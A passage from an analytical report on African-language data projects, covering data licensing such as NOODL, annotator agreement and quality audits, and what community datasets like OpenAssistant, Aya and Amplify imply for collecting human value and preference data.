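NOODL comes with a form called the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet. Contributors use it to record who did what and to agree at the outset what percentage of the dataset each accounts for. This helps with credit, because users facing a long, unclear list of contributors tend to name nobody. It also gives a project a way to divide any money. If a company paid \$10,000 and the sheet gave the 59 speakers 60% between them, each would receive about \$102, and other Dholuo speakers would receive nothing.

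Benefits other than money can reach more people. DhoNam's page suggests language-learning apps, translation tools, scholarships and projects that create jobs. The licence makes a benefit a condition of use, but the page only encourages users from developed countries to offer one, so a company that wanted to give nothing would cite the page.

### Esethu and Kaitiakitanga

During the consultation on NOODL, some people objected to dividing the world into developing and high-income countries. Several of them, from the African research lab Lelapa AI, wanted to divide it into Africa and everywhere else. Tarkowski reports that the lab then wrote its own licence, Esethu, which was inspired by NOODL but uses that division. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) present Esethu as part of a plan for paying for and governing data, with an isiXhosa speech dataset as the first test. Under such a division,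 a company in Shanghai counts as an outsider, and so does a volunteer in Bolivia who has no more money than one in Malawi.

The Kaitiakitanga licence is older than both. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, wrote it around the idea of guardianship, in which an organisation looks after data for a community and makes sure the community benefits. Te Hiku Media feared that by simply opening up their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

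NOODL would require Te Hiku Media to provide a benefit before using DhoNam, just as it would a Californian company, because New Zealand is a high-income country. Classifying users by country doesn't account for poor or colonised communities within rich countries. A guardian can judge each request separately, but that takes work, and everyone else has to trust the guardian's decisions.

### Objections and replies

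Some advocates of openness objected that NOODL was fencing off a commons, a resource that anybody can use. Tarkowski replies that open licensing has always included restrictions, since some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. Okorie and Omino argue that licences should follow the legal principle that fair outcomes sometimes require different treatment. South Africa's Constitutional Court applied this principle in 2022, when it ruled that copyright law can't treat people with visual disabilities as if they were in the same position as other readers.

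The argument supports treating users differently, but a user's country is a rough guide to their resources. A large bank in Lagos gets NOODL's free terms. CIPIT defines eligible people as citizens and residents of a developing country, so an unemployed Kenyan graduate living in Lisbon may not qualify.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers. Mozilla's site already lets uploaders approve each request before the download starts, and it will soon let them charge for access, according to the Mozilla Foundation. DhoNam's page also bans users from re-sharing the data, which helps keep copies from circulating without approval. But the ban conflicts with the NOODL licence, which gives users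 in developing countries the right to share the data.

A company can also avoid NOODL without breaking any rule. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo from 46 speakers under CC0, while DhoNam has 51 hours. Volunteers had validated only 30 of the 120 hours, but a company could check the rest itself. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces another open collection that includes Dholuo. The people who recorded for those projects had every right to do so, but their recordings weaken the DhoNam speakers' bargaining position because companies can get Dholuo recordings from other groups.

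Copyright exceptions could further weaken the NOODL licence. Hackett describes researchers and lawyers who want African countries to permit text and data mining, which would have helped Masakhane to keep using JW300. But people don't need a licence to mine a text if the law already allows it, so an exception that covered companies would let them mine African datasets without giving the benefit that NOODL requires. This is an inference, and a legislature could limit the exception to non-commercial research, but campaigners who want both the exception and licences like NOODL will need to decide which uses the exception should cover.

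Another gap is that NOODL's benefit requirement didn't apply in China when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. The gap comes from the World Bank's categories, which an older Creative Commons licence listed in ScanCode LicenseDB also uses to define a developing nation. Even if the Bank reclassified China, NOODL would give users there five years to comply. Esethu avoids the problem by treating every country outside Africa alike. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one way to separate users, and for some data they would separate users by sector instead.

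Few people have adopted NOODL so far. Tarkowski counts a single dataset, DhoNam, but there are at least four:

- DhoNam, released in December 2025.
- A set of 25,189 South African terminology entries, which Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mafoko*.
- More than 350 clips from Ugandan radio stations, in Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026).
- A set of 2,154 lines of literary translation from Mada into French, also on the Mozilla Data Collective site.

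All four are small. Tarkowski defends this by saying that NOODL isn't necessarily meant to spread widely, because each use should begin with a community discussing what it wants. Not every use began that way. The *Mafoko* team collected its terms from government departments and universities, and the Ugandan stations still own their broadcasts. In both cases, the organisation that assembled the data put NOODL on material that other people had made, so a NOODL label doesn't prove that a community agreed.

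There is also little evidence yet that the benefit-sharing scheme delivers benefits. Tarkowski writes that it isn't fully developed and needs more examples of how it would work in practice.

### Licences that don't fit together

Every new licence also makes it harder to combine datasets. Suppose someone wants to merge two sets of Yoruba sentences, one under CC BY-SA and the other under CC BY-NC. CC BY-SA requires the merged set to carry the same licence, which allows commercial use. CC BY-NC forbids commercial use, so nobody can publish the merged set without breaking one of the two licences.

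Van Gassen checked the licences of more than twenty families of African language datasets and found several problems. Some datasets prohibit derivative works, which rules out even splitting the text into words or adding labels to it. Tanzil has this restriction even though it is marked CC BY. WAXAL's stated licence contradicts the one on its download page. In a collection of Congolese radio, 402 of the 405 source web addresses no longer work.

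Ngobeni and Hailu (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, scored 249 African language projects for legal risk on a scale from 0 to 8 and found most to be at medium or high risk. The scores reflect gaps in documentation and governance, which suggests that a later user would often struggle to find out what is allowed. They don't show that most projects broke the law.

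NOODL also makes it harder to combine datasets. The *Mafoko* team had to leave a 100-entry robotics glossary under its original non-commercial licence, which was incompatible with NOODL. By the same logic, nobody could publish a mixture of DhoNam and MakerereNLP's recordings, because each dataset's licence requires the whole mixture to carry that licence's terms.

The same thing could happen to value data. If a Hausa group, a Yoruba group and an Igbo group each wrote their own licence, each could protect its members well, but it might be impossible to publish a combined Nigerian dataset. Agreeing on a few shared terms before collection starts would prevent this. To change the terms afterwards, the organisers would have to go back to every contributor.

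### When the data are opinions

These licences were written mainly with language and cultural data in mind, not people's answers about religion, politics or family, so any conclusions drawn from them about value data are inferences.

DhoNam speakers read sentences from a screen, so their recordings reveal their voices and dialects but not their opinions. A project that collects values would record opinions too. DhoNam's files list each speaker's gender, age group and county. Only four speakers were in their fifties, and gender and county could narrow those four to one. This matters little for a sentence about robotics, but if the recording were an answer about whether to obey a pastor or how to vote, a neighbour could work out who gave it. DhoNam's page forbids attempts to identify speakers, but this doesn't cover a neighbour who recognises someone without trying.

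Crediting contributors makes it harder to protect their privacy. NOODL is meant to put contributors' names on the record, and people who share their language may be proud to see their names there, but people who share their views on an election may not be. A value project could publish the names of those who want credit in a separate list that doesn't link them to any answers. In a small community, even appearing on the list may be a risk, so people should be able to refuse.

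Withdrawing consent is a separate problem. NOODL's grant to users in developing countries is irrevocable, which suits a sentence about crops better than an opinion, because people change their minds and governments change. A project can promise revocable consent instead, but it can keep that promise only for the copies it controls. In the case of JW300, the publisher got its text removed, but the models trained on it remained. Deleting someone's answers from a preference dataset also doesn't change a reward model that a developer has already trained.

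Retraining the model without those answers has a side effect. Take the 100 people who chose between the two answers about the cousin's school fees, 70 for the gift and 30 for the refusal. If 10 of the 30 withdraw, the gift's share rises from 70% to 78%, and its fitted lead over the refusal goes from

$$\ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85 \quad \text{to} \quad \ln\frac{70}{20} \approx 1.25$$

People with unpopular views have the most to fear from exposure, so they are probably the most likely to withdraw. If they do, the dataset will show more agreement than there really is. Publishing the number of withdrawals with each version would at least alert users to this. A fair consent form would give the date training starts and say that deleting data after that date will affect only later versions of the dataset and later models.

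A group may also object to a summary even when every participant consented. If 59 Dholuo speakers say that relatives should help with school fees, somebody will soon write that Luo people believe this. A Luo woman who took no part and disagrees has a reasonable complaint, which the participants' consent doesn't resolve. Her community could ask for the right to approve summaries before publication, but the people exercising that right might dislike her opinion and could remove evidence that others share it. It would be safer to let the community publish its objections next to the summary and leave the individual labels unchanged.

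Benefit sharing also works differently for opinions. If a company refuses NOODL's terms, Dholuo speakers may lose a dictation tool, but they keep their bargaining position and can offer the data to someone else. People who answer questions about how an AI system should behave usually want the company to use their answers. If the price is too high, the company can go back to its own contractors, and the system will follow their preferences instead. So a value project should probably ask for less money and more commitment from the company, such as a promise to report which answers changed the system.

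## How quality was judged

To decide whether they could trust the labels, most of the language projects had several people label the same items and measured how often they agreed. High agreement is a reasonable sign of quality when every item has a right answer, but when the labels are opinions, it can also mean that the project has lost the differences it set out to collect.

### Measuring agreement

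The simplest measure is the share of items to which two people give the same label. But people who guess will also match some of the time, so most projects correct for the agreement that chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa, written $\kappa$, does this for any number of annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two people label ten items "yes" or "no". They agree on "yes" for four items, agree on "no" for four, and split on the other two, so observed agreement is 0.8. Half of their 20 labels are "yes" and half are "no", so two labels picked at random would match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. If the two people then discuss the split items until they agree on both, observed agreement and kappa both rise to 1.

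*Yor-Sarc* (2026), which describes a dataset of Yoruba sarcasm, calculates observed agreement among three annotators as the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over all items. An item with a two-to-one split scores one-third, because only one of the three pairs agrees.

Kappa is harder to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two people look for hateful posts among 100. Both mark the same 90 as harmless, and they disagree about the other ten. Since 95% of all their labels are "harmless", the agreement expected by chance is 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.9, and kappa is about −0.05. That seems low for two people who agreed on 90% of the posts, but they never agreed that a post was hateful. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, all three annotators agreed on 84% of the items, but kappa was only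 0.25.

For this reason, two of the sentiment projects below used Randolph's kappa. The hate-speech project also used it, because it suits tasks with several annotators. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. For the 100 posts, that gives $(0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The same labels score −0.05 on Fleiss's kappa and 0.8 on Randolph's, so scores from projects that used different measures can't be compared directly.

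### Names in the news

In MasakhaNER (Adelani et al.), volunteers marked names and dates in news articles in ten African languages, with two to six annotators per language. All the annotators co-authored the paper, so they had a professional interest in producing a good dataset.

The team explicitly aimed for high agreement among annotators. It took its labels from a standard English dataset but replaced the "miscellaneous" category with dates, because non-experts might disagree about a vague category. The annotators for each language then discussed their disagreements in workshops. Their software showed them how closely their labels matched and let them correct mistakes.

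For whole names, Fleiss' kappa was at least 0.96 in every language and exactly 1 in Kinyarwanda, Luo, Swahili and Wolof. In those four languages, two people labelled each word, and the team had told them to resolve any conflicts between themselves.

A perfect score mainly shows that the pairs followed this instruction. It can't show how often they disagreed beforehand, or whether Luo news was easier to label than Hausa news, which scored 0.962. Two people can also agree on a wrong label, so having an independent speaker label a sample of the finished text would have been a better test of accuracy.

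Still, discussion probably improved these labels. The disagreements that remained in the other six languages were mostly about which words formed a name. At most a tenth were only about what kind of thing the name referred to, such as a person or a place. If an annotator misses the second word of an organisation's name and a colleague points it out, the correction improves the dataset without removing anyone's opinion.

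### Sentiment and hate speech

It is harder to settle whether a tweet is positive or negative. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, labelled by native speakers as positive, negative or neutral. In 11 of the languages, three people labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label or discarded the tweet if all three labels differed. For Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, two people labelled each tweet independently and a more experienced third person chose the final label.

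Randolph's kappa was 0.20 for Oromo and ranged from 0.41 (Algerian Arabic) to 0.66 (Hausa) for the other languages. If the team calculated kappa from the three labels, the two Oromo annotators gave the same label to only about 47% of tweets.

The causes of disagreement varied:

- Some tweets left out information that a speaker would have heard. One Igbo sentence can be a sincere compliment or a sarcastic question about whether someone will ever talk sense, depending on an intonation that the spelling doesn't show.
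- Some expressions were changing. The Twi word "tweaa" used to be an insult but has become playful.
- Some annotators in Mozambique didn't know all the languages that people had mixed in a single tweet.
- In Oromo, the team found severe problems in the quality of the work, even though it had trained the annotators. It had struggled to find annotators at all, and for Oromo and Tigrinya it also lacked reliable internet access and computers.

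Only the last two of these clearly call for better training or different annotators. Two Twi speakers who disagree about "tweaa" may each be right about how the people they know use it.

Low agreement can also be a sign of faulty instructions. *NaijaSenti* (2022), which describes the Nigerian tweets that later became part of AfriSenti, reports poor agreement in the first two rounds. The team asked the annotators what was wrong and switched to a simpler guide. It also had an independent person decide, instead of going with the majority, when two annotators marked a tweet as positive and the third marked it as negative, or the other way round.

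Whether a tweet counts as hate speech depends even more on who is reading it. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of 15 languages label tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. The word "aboki", for instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its label. Each language also had a lead who checked the paid annotators' work.

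Agreement scores for AfriHate ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. In several languages, including Hausa and isiZulu, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, because a random sample contained too few. The team thinks this step helps explain the high agreement in Hausa and isiZulu. Obvious cases are easier to agree on, so a project can raise its score by choosing clearer items without improving anyone's judgement.

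The rule for merging labels also affects what the data seem to show. With four annotators, a vote can end two against two. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data, reports that "hate" took priority in such ties in five of the languages. That may be sensible for a tool that flags posts for a human moderator, but anyone using the final labels to estimate how much speech Somalis consider hateful would count a tweet as hateful even when only two of its four annotators called it hateful. In the Somali data, all the annotators agreed on only 36% of tweets.

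Both teams published the individual labels along with the merged ones. The AfriSenti team did so because earlier research had shown that majority votes can hide systematic disagreements between people from different backgrounds. Later users can therefore apply a different tie rule, or none. But they can't recover the tweets that a team removed before publication, such as the sarcastic Algerian ones that annotators still disagreed on after two more had joined them.

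### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

A single agreement score can also hide changes during a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students of African languages, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets. They trained on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and then worked separately through seven batches of about 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

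Randolph's kappa over the whole dataset was 0.76, just above 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent agreement. But it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The tweets didn't seem to be getting harder. Long tweets had nearly the same agreement as short ones, and tweets that software had trouble recognising as Setswana had the same agreement as the rest. Annotators didn't agree less on tweets they labelled quickly, either. But two of the annotators began to give the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention. The fifth batch also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines at their university.

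The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last person's label for a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in a live online session. They expect that annotators would agree much more on the same tweets if the schedule were better.

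The timing may not be the cause, though. In the later batches, the students spread their work over more days and showed more signs of fatigue, so some of the gap between 0.98 and 0.65 probably comes from fatigue. An experiment that randomly assigned batches to short and long schedules could separate the two effects.

The 0.98 is a little odd. Most of the students' disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and the researchers regard this boundary as truly ambiguous in Setswana political talk, which is often indirect or ironic. Yet when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, the disagreement almost disappeared. They couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but we can't tell from the timestamps whether they were sitting in the same room and talking. If they were, the 0.98 partly reflects their conversation. A live joint session would therefore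 be a risky way to improve quality in a project about values.

### Speakers who checked other people's data

Agreement scores come from the people who made a dataset. Speakers have also audited data made by others and found problems the original checks had missed.

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, many of them from Masakhane, to inspect text that software had gathered from the web. The volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 collections, with each collection covering one language in one of five large public datasets. They marked whether each line was in the right language, whether it was language at all and, for translated pairs, whether the translation was correct.

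In 15 of the 205 collections, the sample contained no correct sentences. One of the five datasets, CCAligned, pairs web pages with their translations. Its makers had people check six languages and reported that over 90% of the document pairs were correct. The volunteers checked individual sentences in 65 of its languages, and in 44 of those, fewer than half were correct.

Averages had helped to hide these failures. In OSCAR, another of the datasets, 99% of the audited text was correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 87% when they were weighted equally. Seven of the 51 languages had no correct sentences. The volunteers had concentrated on the smallest languages, so these percentages don't describe the datasets as a whole. But averages could also hide failures in value data. If a question is badly translated into Dendi, the Dendi answers could be useless while the overall quality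 score barely changes.

The audit took little work. A native speaker could check 100 clean English sentences in under two minutes, though someone using a dictionary for an unfamiliar language might need two hours. Only one person rated each sentence, so the volunteers could have made mistakes. Such mistakes matter little when a collection labelled as one language contains none of it, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that even people who didn't speak a language well could spot that kind of fault.

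FLORES, a widely used test of translation software, had gone through much more careful checks. Reviewers had assessed a fifth of the translations in its first version and accepted those that scored at least 90 out of 100. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) describe how volunteers who were native speakers went through the translations again. They changed the following shares of the test's two public parts:

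| Language | First part (997 sentences) | Second part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | – | 8.2% |

The Hausa volunteers suspected that someone had used translation software for much of the text. Several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's, although few whole sentences did. The text rendered the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as "Iyayen Tsararru", roughly "planned parents".

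The two Hausa figures are too far apart to accept without question. The volunteers changed far fewer sentences in the second part but rewrote those more heavily, making about 40 edits per 100 words compared with 19 in the first. They may have corrected only the worst sentences in the second part, in which case 6.9% understates the problem.

Some of the corrections were matters of taste. The Northern Sotho text used "pabamente", borrowed from English, for "pavement", and the reviewers pointed out that the language has its own terms. Speakers who use the borrowed word every day might disagree. In the Hausa text, however, "planned parents" was a mistranslation of an organisation's name, and any Hausa speaker who knew the organisation would change it. Reporting one total for both kinds of correction makes it hard to know how bad the original was.

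### What discussion does to a value question

Masakhane brought much of this experience together in its *Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who build datasets. Masakhane advises having annotators label the same samples during training, comparing the results, and repeating this calibration "until acceptable agreement is reached". It also advises recording annotators' backgrounds, such as region and language, where this is ethical, so that dataset builders can look for biases later.

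Both are good advice for marking names. On a value question, though, calibration can hide differences between groups. Suppose most annotators from villages prefer that the user help the cousin with school fees, and most from cities prefer that the user decline. If the project trains them until they agree, region will no longer predict their answers, and an analyst using the recorded backgrounds will wrongly conclude that region makes no difference.

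The *Playbook*'s glossary gives three explanations for low agreement, all of which a coordinator can address: unclear guidelines, an ambiguous task, or annotators who need more training. It doesn't mention that annotators may all understand the question but want different things. People in this community know about that possibility, since several *Playbook* editors also worked on AfriHate and *Beyond Majority Voting*. But a new coordinator who reads only the glossary would probably respond to a real disagreement with more training.

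The two people who split on two items out of ten could talk until they agree on all ten. That conversation fixes two mistakes if the items are names, but it removes the only evidence that the two people differ if the items are pairs of answers about family duty. Kappa rises from 0.6 to 1 in both cases, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

The effect on a reward model can be large. When 70% of annotators preferred the gift to the cousin over the refusal, the gift's fitted lead was about 0.85. Suppose there are ten annotators, and two of the three who prefer the refusal switch during a workshop. The lead becomes $\ln(9/1)$, or about 2.2. If the last one switches too, no finite lead fits best, and training will push the scores further apart until something else stops it. The final labels are the same whether the people who switched were persuaded, were junior to the others, or were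 tired of arguing.

There are good reasons to let people discuss their answers, even about values. Someone may not have considered that the cousin's school will expel her if the fees aren't paid, and may sincerely change their mind on hearing it. A considered opinion is arguably a better guide for an AI system than a first reaction. That is a reason to collect a second answer after the discussion while keeping the first. With both, a project can report how many people changed their answers and in which direction. The comparison should also show whether everyone moved towards the view of the most senior person in the room.

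### Keeping the first answers

A value project can get most of the benefit of discussion without this loss if it changes the order of the work and limits what people talk about:

1. Each person answers alone, and the project saves that answer permanently.
2. Each person explains in their own words what the question asks and what each of the two AI answers recommends.
3. The group discusses only differences in these explanations. If one person thought the cousin wanted money for a wedding, the others can correct that.
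4. Anyone who misunderstood answers again, alone. The project keeps both answers and records why there are two.
5. The coordinator doesn't ask people to defend their preferences or tell them what the others chose.

Agreement scores should come from the answers in the first step. *Gold vs. Translation* similarly calculated agreement from labels saved before a model-assisted review, so the review couldn't raise the score. Agreement among the explanations in the second step would also be worth measuring. A high score there does indicate quality, because the explanations can be wrong.

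A project that doesn't press annotators to agree needs other ways to catch careless work, and some of the Setswana team's suggestions fit well. One is to check the log for long runs of the same label, which are visible whether or not anyone else agrees with the annotator. Another is to have people relabel a few early items at the start of each batch. For value questions, the project could compare the new answers with the same person's old ones. This would catch someone who clicks at random without penalizing someone who consistently holds an unusual opinion. People do change their minds, so a few reversals shouldn't disqualify anybody.

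The price of keeping individual answers is noise. Suppose everyone accidentally picks the wrong option 5% of the time. If there is a right answer, a majority vote of three people reduces the error rate to about 0.7%, but individual labels keep all of the slips. When the aim is to learn how opinion divides, though, slips do limited damage. If 70% of people truly prefer the gift, the project will record about 68%:

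$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.68$$

Slips lower the fitted lead from 0.85 to about 0.75, a much smaller error than the jump to 2.2 after two of ten people gave way in a workshop. A project that estimates its slip rate from repeated questions can also correct for the error.

Small groups are a bigger problem. If a project asks 100 people from a population in which 70% prefer the gift, its estimate of that share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If it asks only ten, the typical error is about 14 points. Keeping individual labels lets researchers compare, say, older women in two regions, but the comparison is still unreliable if either group is small.

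The same shortage affects models that try to learn each annotator's judgements. Belay and colleagues tested such models on sentiment, emotion and hate-speech data, mostly in African languages. For Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, which gives a model little to learn from. On Amharic hate speech, a set of 11 models, one per annotator, scored about 39 out of 100, while a single model trained on majority labels scored 72.

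Grouping annotators who tended to agree with each other, and modeling each group, raised the Amharic score to 73. Across the three tasks, these group-based models usually beat majority voting. The gains may be inflated, because the study's majority-vote model scored only 21 on isiZulu hate speech, whereas the AfriHate team had scored about 81 with the same base model, similar data and longer training.

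The test also doesn't measure whether grouping preserves minority opinions, a limitation that matters more for values. Belay and colleagues combined the groups' predictions by majority vote and compared the result with the majority's labels, so a model can do well without predicting the minority's answers at all. To measure this, someone would have to hide some of each annotator's own labels and check how well the model predicts them, with separate scores for the people most often outvoted.

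## Community projects that collected instructions, preferences and safety labels

Several communities have already produced data for training or testing AI assistants by writing example answers, ranking answers, or labelling requests as safe or unsafe. These data may show what speakers find harmful, how they apply categories that somebody else wrote, or what they want an assistant to do. These are different things, though any of the data can be taken as evidence of people's values.

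A speaker's answer to one of these questions may not predict their answers to the others. For example, they might see no harm in either reply about the cousin's school fees and label both "financial advice" because a guide says to, but still want the assistant to recommend the gift.

### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as a volunteer effort to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote most of the dataset's 161,443 messages and gave 461,292 quality ratings.

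Volunteers did one small task at a time on a website. One wrote an opening request, and others checked it for spam and quality. If it passed and was chosen by lottery, several people each wrote a reply as the assistant. Other volunteers rated these replies and ranked them from best to worst. Somebody then continued the conversation as the user, so each request grew into a tree of possible conversations. The volunteers completed 10,968 trees.

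Under the published settings, each reply needed three reviews and three rankings. Volunteers earned points for their work, and more points if others ranked their replies highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints. They searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned users who pasted in replies from ChatGPT. Keeping these replies out matters for values as well as quality, because they bring in OpenAI's choices about how an assistant should behave.

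The organisers told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first, and not by personal beliefs. If a user asked the assistant for its opinion, the reply had to present at least two common viewpoints without endorsing any. A volunteer who thought the assistant should simply tell people to help their relatives would have had to write a more balanced reply, and to rank balanced replies above ones that gave that advice. So the rankings mostly measure how volunteers applied the organisers' rules, even though they look like preference data. Volunteers could propose changes to those rules, which gave them more say than most contractors get.

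The project then merged each set of rankings into a single ranking, because Kilcher and colleagues wanted a consensus for a general-purpose assistant. They used a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. With only two replies, the method is equivalent to a majority vote.

Merging exaggerates agreement. Suppose volunteers had ranked by their own views, and 70% of them preferred the gift to the refusal. Three people drawn at random would put the gift first with probability

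$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

Over many similar requests, a reward model trained on the merged rankings would learn to score the gift about 1.29 higher, compared with 0.85 if it were trained on the individual rankings. In the merged ranking for any single request, a two-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote. According to OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* (2023), each published message has one field for its rank, so later users can't recover the split from that field.

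### Who wrote OpenAssistant's data

English and Spanish made up 71% of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues attribute this to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community and to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. None of the 35 languages came from sub-Saharan Africa. The only major African language was Arabic, with 666 messages, and it is unclear how many of those came from Africa.

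*Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, which LAION, the group behind OpenAssistant, lists as the dataset's final version, has 208,584 messages. They include 1,405 in Esperanto and 217 in Bavarian, but still none in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic or any other language of sub-Saharan Africa. Anyone could join, but the networks that spread news of the project rarely reached speakers of these languages.

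A small number of "power users" supplied a large part of the data, so Kilcher and colleagues warn that it probably over-represents these users' values and interests. They also report that 89.1% of respondents to a survey on the project's chat server identified as male and that the median age was 26. Only 270 people responded, about 2% of the volunteers, so the figures for all volunteers could be quite different.

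Kilcher and colleagues trained several models on the data and report consistent improvements over the models they started from, though one based on Pythia fell from 60.33 to 60.28 on a set of standard tests. Training on the rankings raised one LLaMA model's rating for chat answers from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15.

They suspect that the rankings helped less than OpenAI's because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a machine. A value project could have the same problem if speakers compare two thoughtful answers from their neighbours, since their choices may show little about the faults of a chatbot's answers.

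The project's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced in October 2023 that it was closing. According to Willison's summary of the announcement, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, other teams had used the dataset, but the organisers could no longer justify the work of running the servers and the moderation.

### Aya

Aya, which the AI company Cohere's research community ran for about a year, did much better at reaching speakers of African languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) describes 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Developers use such pairs, called instruction data, to teach a model to follow instructions. The project's 2,997 registered users lived in 119 countries.

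Contributors could do three things:

1. Write a new prompt and its answer in their own language. The organisers encouraged them to draw on their culture, history and region. This gave 138,844 pairs.
2. Edit an existing pair, which might come from another contributor or from a machine-translated dataset. This gave the other 65,270.
3. Rate pairs that other people had edited.

The dataset includes every original pair, along with its edited version if the edit changed at least five characters. Readers can therefore see what a second speaker changed, which they can't do with OpenAssistant's merged rankings.

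The organisers also influenced the edits. Contributors earned two points for a new pair and up to three for rating and editing one, and the guidelines urged them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Halfway through, the organisers added a score based on reviewers' ratings. Answers then became noticeably longer, and edited answers were on average 25% longer than before. Reviewers also tended to approve longer pairs, though the correlation was weak (0.27).

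Longer answers may help train a model to write fluently. But if someone answers the question about school fees with "Help her, she's family", a second contributor could earn points by adding three sentences that weigh both sides. The edited version might be rated higher but no longer express the first person's view.

Aya records something about what people want an assistant to say, because speakers wrote the answers. But many prompts, such as a published question about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia, leave little room for values. An Igbo example is a question about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival, and the answer describes thanksgiving, feasting and music. Another Igbo speaker might describe the festival differently, or object to it on religious grounds, but the contributors weren't asked to choose between rival answers.

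### One Zulu contributor

African languages account for 27.4% of Aya's contributions, although they made up only 14 of the 101 languages the organisers first planned to cover. Wolof wasn't in the plan but was added because speakers contributed enough. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has 14,597 pairs, more than any other language in the dataset.

Malagasy is also among the languages in which the work was spread most evenly, while in Zulu one person did all of it. In 12 of the 65 languages, the five most active contributors wrote everything, and the median language had 15 contributors. Singh and colleagues set no quotas, and most people soon stopped contributing. The average contributor was active on five days.

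The 27.4% means that a model could be trained on a fair amount of text in African languages, but the number of people who contributed that text varied enormously. If a developer trains an assistant on Aya, the tone of its advice in Zulu may come from one volunteer. The Igbo evaluator in Masakhane's translation study had a similar influence over one test, but the Aya volunteer could influence how a product responds to millions of people.

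A single contributor can also introduce a technical fault. One person who submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic used the first part of a text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, without asking a question. This habit would have little effect on the data for a language with hundreds of contributors.

Some obstacles were easy to remove. At first people could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google accounts. They also made the site work on phones, which 46% of users relied on. Neither change could even out how much work each person did. A project collecting many people's values would need to limit how much it takes from each person or give less weight to the most active.

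Cohere has since released further models under the Aya name. One of them, Tiny Aya, appears in the AfriGuard tests below.

### Amplify's experts

Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda ran the Amplify Initiative, a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. They recruited professionals such as nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers and pastors to write prompts that might lead an AI model to give a harmful answer. The team trained 259 experts, of whom 155 wrote 8,091 prompts, an average of 52 each (Rashid et al., *Amplify Initiative*, 2025).

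Before the experts started, the project team chose seven sensitive domains, including health, education and religion, and five themes, including misinformation, stereotypes and hate speech. It took many of the topics within the domains from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and local researchers advised it on the themes.

The experts then trained in workshops and on a phone app, which unlocked the writing task when they finished the training. They wrote each prompt, tagged its topic and theme, and marked any social group it concerned. The app rejected near-duplicates. Afterwards, team members who knew the language and region checked whether the prompts were coherent, relevant and grounded in local life. Participants could request payment through the app.

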